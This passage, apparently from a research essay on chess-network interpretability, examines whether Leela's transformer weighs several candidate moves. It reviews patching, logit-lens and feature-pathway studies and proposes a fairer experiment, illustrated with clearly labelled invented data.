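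The results also leave open how many lines the network represents at once. Cruz's curves are averages over many puzzles. If the network followed only line A in half the puzzles and only line B in the rest, the averages would show effects from both, even though the network followed only one line in each puzzle. Results for individual puzzles would help settle this, but they couldn't reveal a third candidate because Cruz tracked the squares of only two lines.

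L12H12 seems to handle the two lines independently. Cruz saw it link them only in hand-made positions with two different checkmates, where it also passed information from the third ply of one line to the first ply of the other. These positions are very unusual, and in one of them the network chose neither checkmate.

Jenner's informal test, which used positions with two ways to force checkmate, comes closer to testing whether the network compares candidate moves. Disturbing both lines damaged the network's evaluation more than the two separate effects added together, a result he likened to a logical "or" in a podcast interview (AXRP's *38.3*). Because each position had two such lines, the test could reveal at most two candidates.

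The most candidates any of these researchers have traced in one position is three. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. They replaced its layers with approximations built from many small units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features represent something recognisable, such as an enemy rook protecting a certain square. For a given move, they traced a "reasoning pathway", which consists of the features that most affect the move's probability and the links between those features.

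In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8 percent. It gives 35.8 percent to a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1 percent to a queen capture on d7. The researchers traced a pathway for each of the three moves and tested some of the features. When they changed the activations to indicate that Black's rook protected the pawn on h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3 percent.

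These three moves are plausibly candidates, but the network doesn't seem to have compared their outcomes properly, since checkmate beats any other outcome. When Lin and colleagues removed White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the mating move's share jumped to 91.7 percent. The example also requires no look-ahead, because the first move ends the game.

Counting pathways would not be a reliable way to count candidates in general, because the method can produce a pathway for any move a researcher names. Even a terrible move gets its low probability from something in the network, so the researcher would need a cut-off to separate real candidates from the rest.

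Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways of the two most probable moves in a larger set of positions. They listed the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. The average was 7 percent, or about 13 shared features. When one move was clearly the most probable, the average fell to 1.6 percent, or about three features. When the same piece made both moves, it rose to 13.7 percent, or about 24 features.

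Removing a feature also affected later features on its own pathway far more than those on the other. In positions with a clear favourite, the average effects were 67.1 and 1.8 percent. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. Like Cruz's results, it suggests that the network computes the scores of the two moves largely separately, but it isn't evidence that the network compares the outcomes before the final step. The low overlap may also make the pathways look more separate than they are. If two moves share nearly all the probability, a feature that raises both scores equally will hardly change either probability, so it will appear on neither list.

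### Favourites that change from layer to layer

The logit lens covers every legal move, so it isn't limited to one, two or three candidates. Sandmann and colleagues used it to read out move probabilities at the input and after each of Leela's 15 layers, which they number from 0 to 14. In one of their puzzles, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 and then giving checkmate with a rook on h6. The table shows some of the readings, and its last column gives the effective number of moves for each, calculated with the formula.

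| Reading | Favourite | Second choice | Effective number of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Queen to f2 (24%) | Queen to d3 (12%) | 7.9 |
| Layer 2 | Queen takes b2 (24%) | Queen takes d2 (21%) | 6.5 |
| Layer 6 | **Knight to g3** (27%) | Queen to g1 (23%) | 5.4 |
| Layer 8 | **Knight to g3** (20%) | Queen takes f4 (18%) | 6.9 |
| Layer 9 | Queen to g1 (49%) | **Knight to g3** (19%) | 3.4 |
| Layer 11 | **Knight to g3** (39%) | Rook to h6 (28%) | 3.5 |
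| Layer 12 | Rook to h6 (52%) | **Knight to g3** (28%) | 2.8 |
| Layer 13 | **Knight to g3** (49%) | Pawn to h6 (15%) | 3.6 |
| Output | **Knight to g3** (88%) | Rook to e8 (1%) | 1.3 |

Across all the readings, eight different moves ranked first at some point. The winning sacrifice lost first place twice and regained it both times. This looks a lot like a player who tries one candidate, leaves it for another and then returns to the first.

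But the highest effective number in the table is the input reading, taken before the network can have examined any move's consequences. The lens's probabilities always add up to 100 percent, so some move has to get the highest probability whether or not the network has considered it.

The order in which moves become the top choice also fits a series of improving rules of thumb. In this puzzle, the readings first rank queen moves highly in general, then captures, and later checks. To show that the queen check on g1 was a real candidate in layers 9 and 10, a researcher would need to find that its likely follow-up mattered in those layers.

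Sandmann and colleagues also collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an inner layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not. Human players usually drop a move because its line turns out worse than they hoped or another move looks better. The network seems to drop these moves for a different reason, because when Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the positions after the correct move and after the move it had chosen, it rated the correct move's winning chances higher in 97 percent of the puzzles.

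The network's look-ahead also seemed to work normally. A probe could still identify the third ply of the correct line with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles the network solved. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe moves was overriding the solution. They adjusted the activations in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

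This is good evidence that a move can appear in the middle of the network and then disappear for reasons other than a comparison of lines. It doesn't rule out comparison in other positions, since the forgotten puzzles are cases where the network went wrong.

### Look-ahead or learned patterns

Another commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues argued that even their results don't require look-ahead, because the network could have learned *multi-move patterns*, arrangements of pieces that usually make a particular combination work.

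The critic used the knight sacrifice on g6 as an example. From many games, a network could learn that this move tends to be good when Black's king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8 and a white rook can reach the h-file. It would then learn that the sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. Such a network needs information about h4, so patching that square would harm its play just as it harmed Leela's.

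The critic sees real look-ahead as a general procedure that plays out the expected moves and assesses the resulting position, so it can handle new exceptions. A network that relies on patterns might have a component that computes where the bishop can go, but it wouldn't connect this with the sacrifice unless its training had included similar cases.

Jenner replied that there is a continuum between the two. A network could learn the pattern for those exact squares, or also for their mirror image, or for any piece landing on a square whose defender can't move. A network that keeps generalising ends up with something close to a general method. He guessed that Leela's network is somewhere in the middle, and he thought the attention heads were evidence of mechanisms that work in many kinds of positions.

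Cruz later found some support for this view. L12H12 responds to similar arrangements of landing squares in plies one to three, three to five and five to seven, which suggests a reusable mechanism. That mechanism could still be part of a large system of patterns.

The critic also suggested training a network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but removing one tactical theme from the checkmate examples. If the network looks ahead, it should still predict checkmates with that theme by following the moves it already knows how to choose. Jenner expected a network to succeed with a narrow theme but was less sure about a broad one. He thought the result would also depend on how much of the computation the two tasks shared, so success would not clearly favour either side.

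The same objection applies to candidate moves. Two patterns can fit the same position, and each can raise the score of a different move. Cruz could therefore have found effects from two lines even if the network does no search.

### A fairer test

A better experiment would allow for more than two candidates. It would use six groups of positions, with one good move in the first group, two nearly equal good moves in the second, and so on up to six. A strong engine could select the positions, for example by requiring the good moves to be within a tenth of a pawn of each other and all other moves to be at least half a pawn worse. The number of legal moves should be similar across groups, so that it doesn't affect the comparison.

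Ordinary games would be a better source of positions than puzzles. The researcher would also have to relax Cruz's filters, because six lines with separate landing squares for their first and third plies would need 12 different squares, and such positions would be extremely rare. It would be more practical to let some lines share squares and patch only the squares that belong to a single line.

The researcher should test every legal move, because a search also considers moves it rejects. An engine can supply the best reply and follow-up for each. The researcher then patches the landing squares of these later moves, layer by layer, and measures how much the first move's score changes relative to an unrelated move. The score could rise or fall. If the network has rejected a move because of a strong reply, disturbing its representation of that reply should raise the move's score.

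Rejected candidates may still be hard to find. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz found much direct effect from patching the opponent's reply when it landed on a square of its own. Cruz's probes could identify those replies, so the network may use the information in a way that patching a single square doesn't reveal.

Legal moves that no player mentions and that an outer search hardly visits can serve as controls. They show how large an effect to expect for moves that are probably not candidates. Each candidate needs controls of the same kind, so that a knight capture, for example, is compared with other knight captures.

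The cut-off has to be strict. Suppose a position has 40 legal moves, of which 37 are not candidates and serve as controls. If one control in 20 passes the cut-off by chance, each layer will show nearly two false candidates on average, about as many as the expected number of real ones. If one in 1,000 passes, the average falls to 0.04 per layer. A set of 600 positions would contain roughly 20,000 control moves, enough to set such a cut-off on half the positions and count candidates in the other half.

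Strong players should think aloud about some of the same positions. Thirty players rated around 2200 could each spend ten minutes on one position from every group. With 60 positions, this would give three think-aloud protocols per position and take each player about an hour. The human count should include only candidates to which the player imagined a reply. The players would see only the current position, while Leela's original network also receives the seven positions before it. Jenner and colleagues adapted a version that uses only the current board, and using it would make the comparison fairer.

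In this example with invented numbers, a position has four good moves, A to D, and the cut-off, based on the controls, is 0.5. The table gives the change in each move's score when the researcher patches that move's follow-up square.

| First move | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1.1** | **1.4** | 0.2 |
| B | **0.8** | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | **0.9** | **0.7** |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
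| Largest change for any other move | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

*Invented data. Bold numbers are above the cut-off.*

The simultaneous count, the number of moves that pass the cut-off at a given layer, is two at layer 6, two at layer 9 and one at layer 12. The total count over these layers is three, because moves A, B and C each pass the cut-off at least once.

Suppose the output gives A 45 percent, D 30 percent, C 15 percent and B 2 percent. Counting every move above 10 percent would also give three candidates, but it would wrongly include D, which shows no sign of a follow-up, and leave out B, which seems to have been a candidate early on.

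The network's evaluation can help show whether it compares the lines. Suppose it gives White an 80 percent chance of winning, and that patching A's line at layer 9 lowers this to 78 percent, patching C's lowers it to 77, and patching both lowers it to 45. Either line alone is enough to keep the evaluation high, as it would be if the network used the better of the two. D is still a good move on the board, but it doesn't prevent the drop, which fits the finding that D is not a candidate at this layer.

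If patching the two lines separately had lowered the evaluation to 62 and 63 percent, the losses of 18 and 17 points would have added up to the joint loss of 35. That would have suggested that the network was adding up favourable signs instead of choosing the better line.

Two learned patterns could still produce the first result if either alone was enough to signal a win. To test this, the researcher could change the board so that A's line fails for a reason that hardly ever occurs in the training games, while C's line still works. If the network reliably switched to C in many such positions, the pattern explanation would be much less convincing.

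### What different counts would show

A count of one would mean little in positions with a single good move, since strong players often consider very few there. If the count stayed at one with six equally good moves, it would be evidence that the network does not search among first moves. The network might instead be following one line, recognising a pattern, or comparing different replies to one first move, as Campitelli's International Master did for half an hour. The researcher would first have to check that the method can detect two candidates in positions where other evidence suggests they exist, such as those with two separate checkmates.

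A count of two to five would be similar to the human figures. A single matching average could easily be a coincidence, so the similarity would be more convincing if the network's count rose and fell with the players' counts across the six groups. Because recognition also predicts short lists, the case for search would be strong only if the network also passed the tests of comparison, especially in unfamiliar positions.

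A much higher count, say ten or more, would not rule out search, but the researcher would need to see where the traces occur. The network has to score every legal move, and Lin and colleagues found that the information behind its preferred move becomes concentrated on that move's own two squares in the later layers. Many first moves with no sign of their follow-ups would therefore suggest that the network only scores them all in parallel. If their follow-ups also appeared in the middle layers, that would be evidence of broad look-ahead, and a test of comparison could then determine whether it was search.
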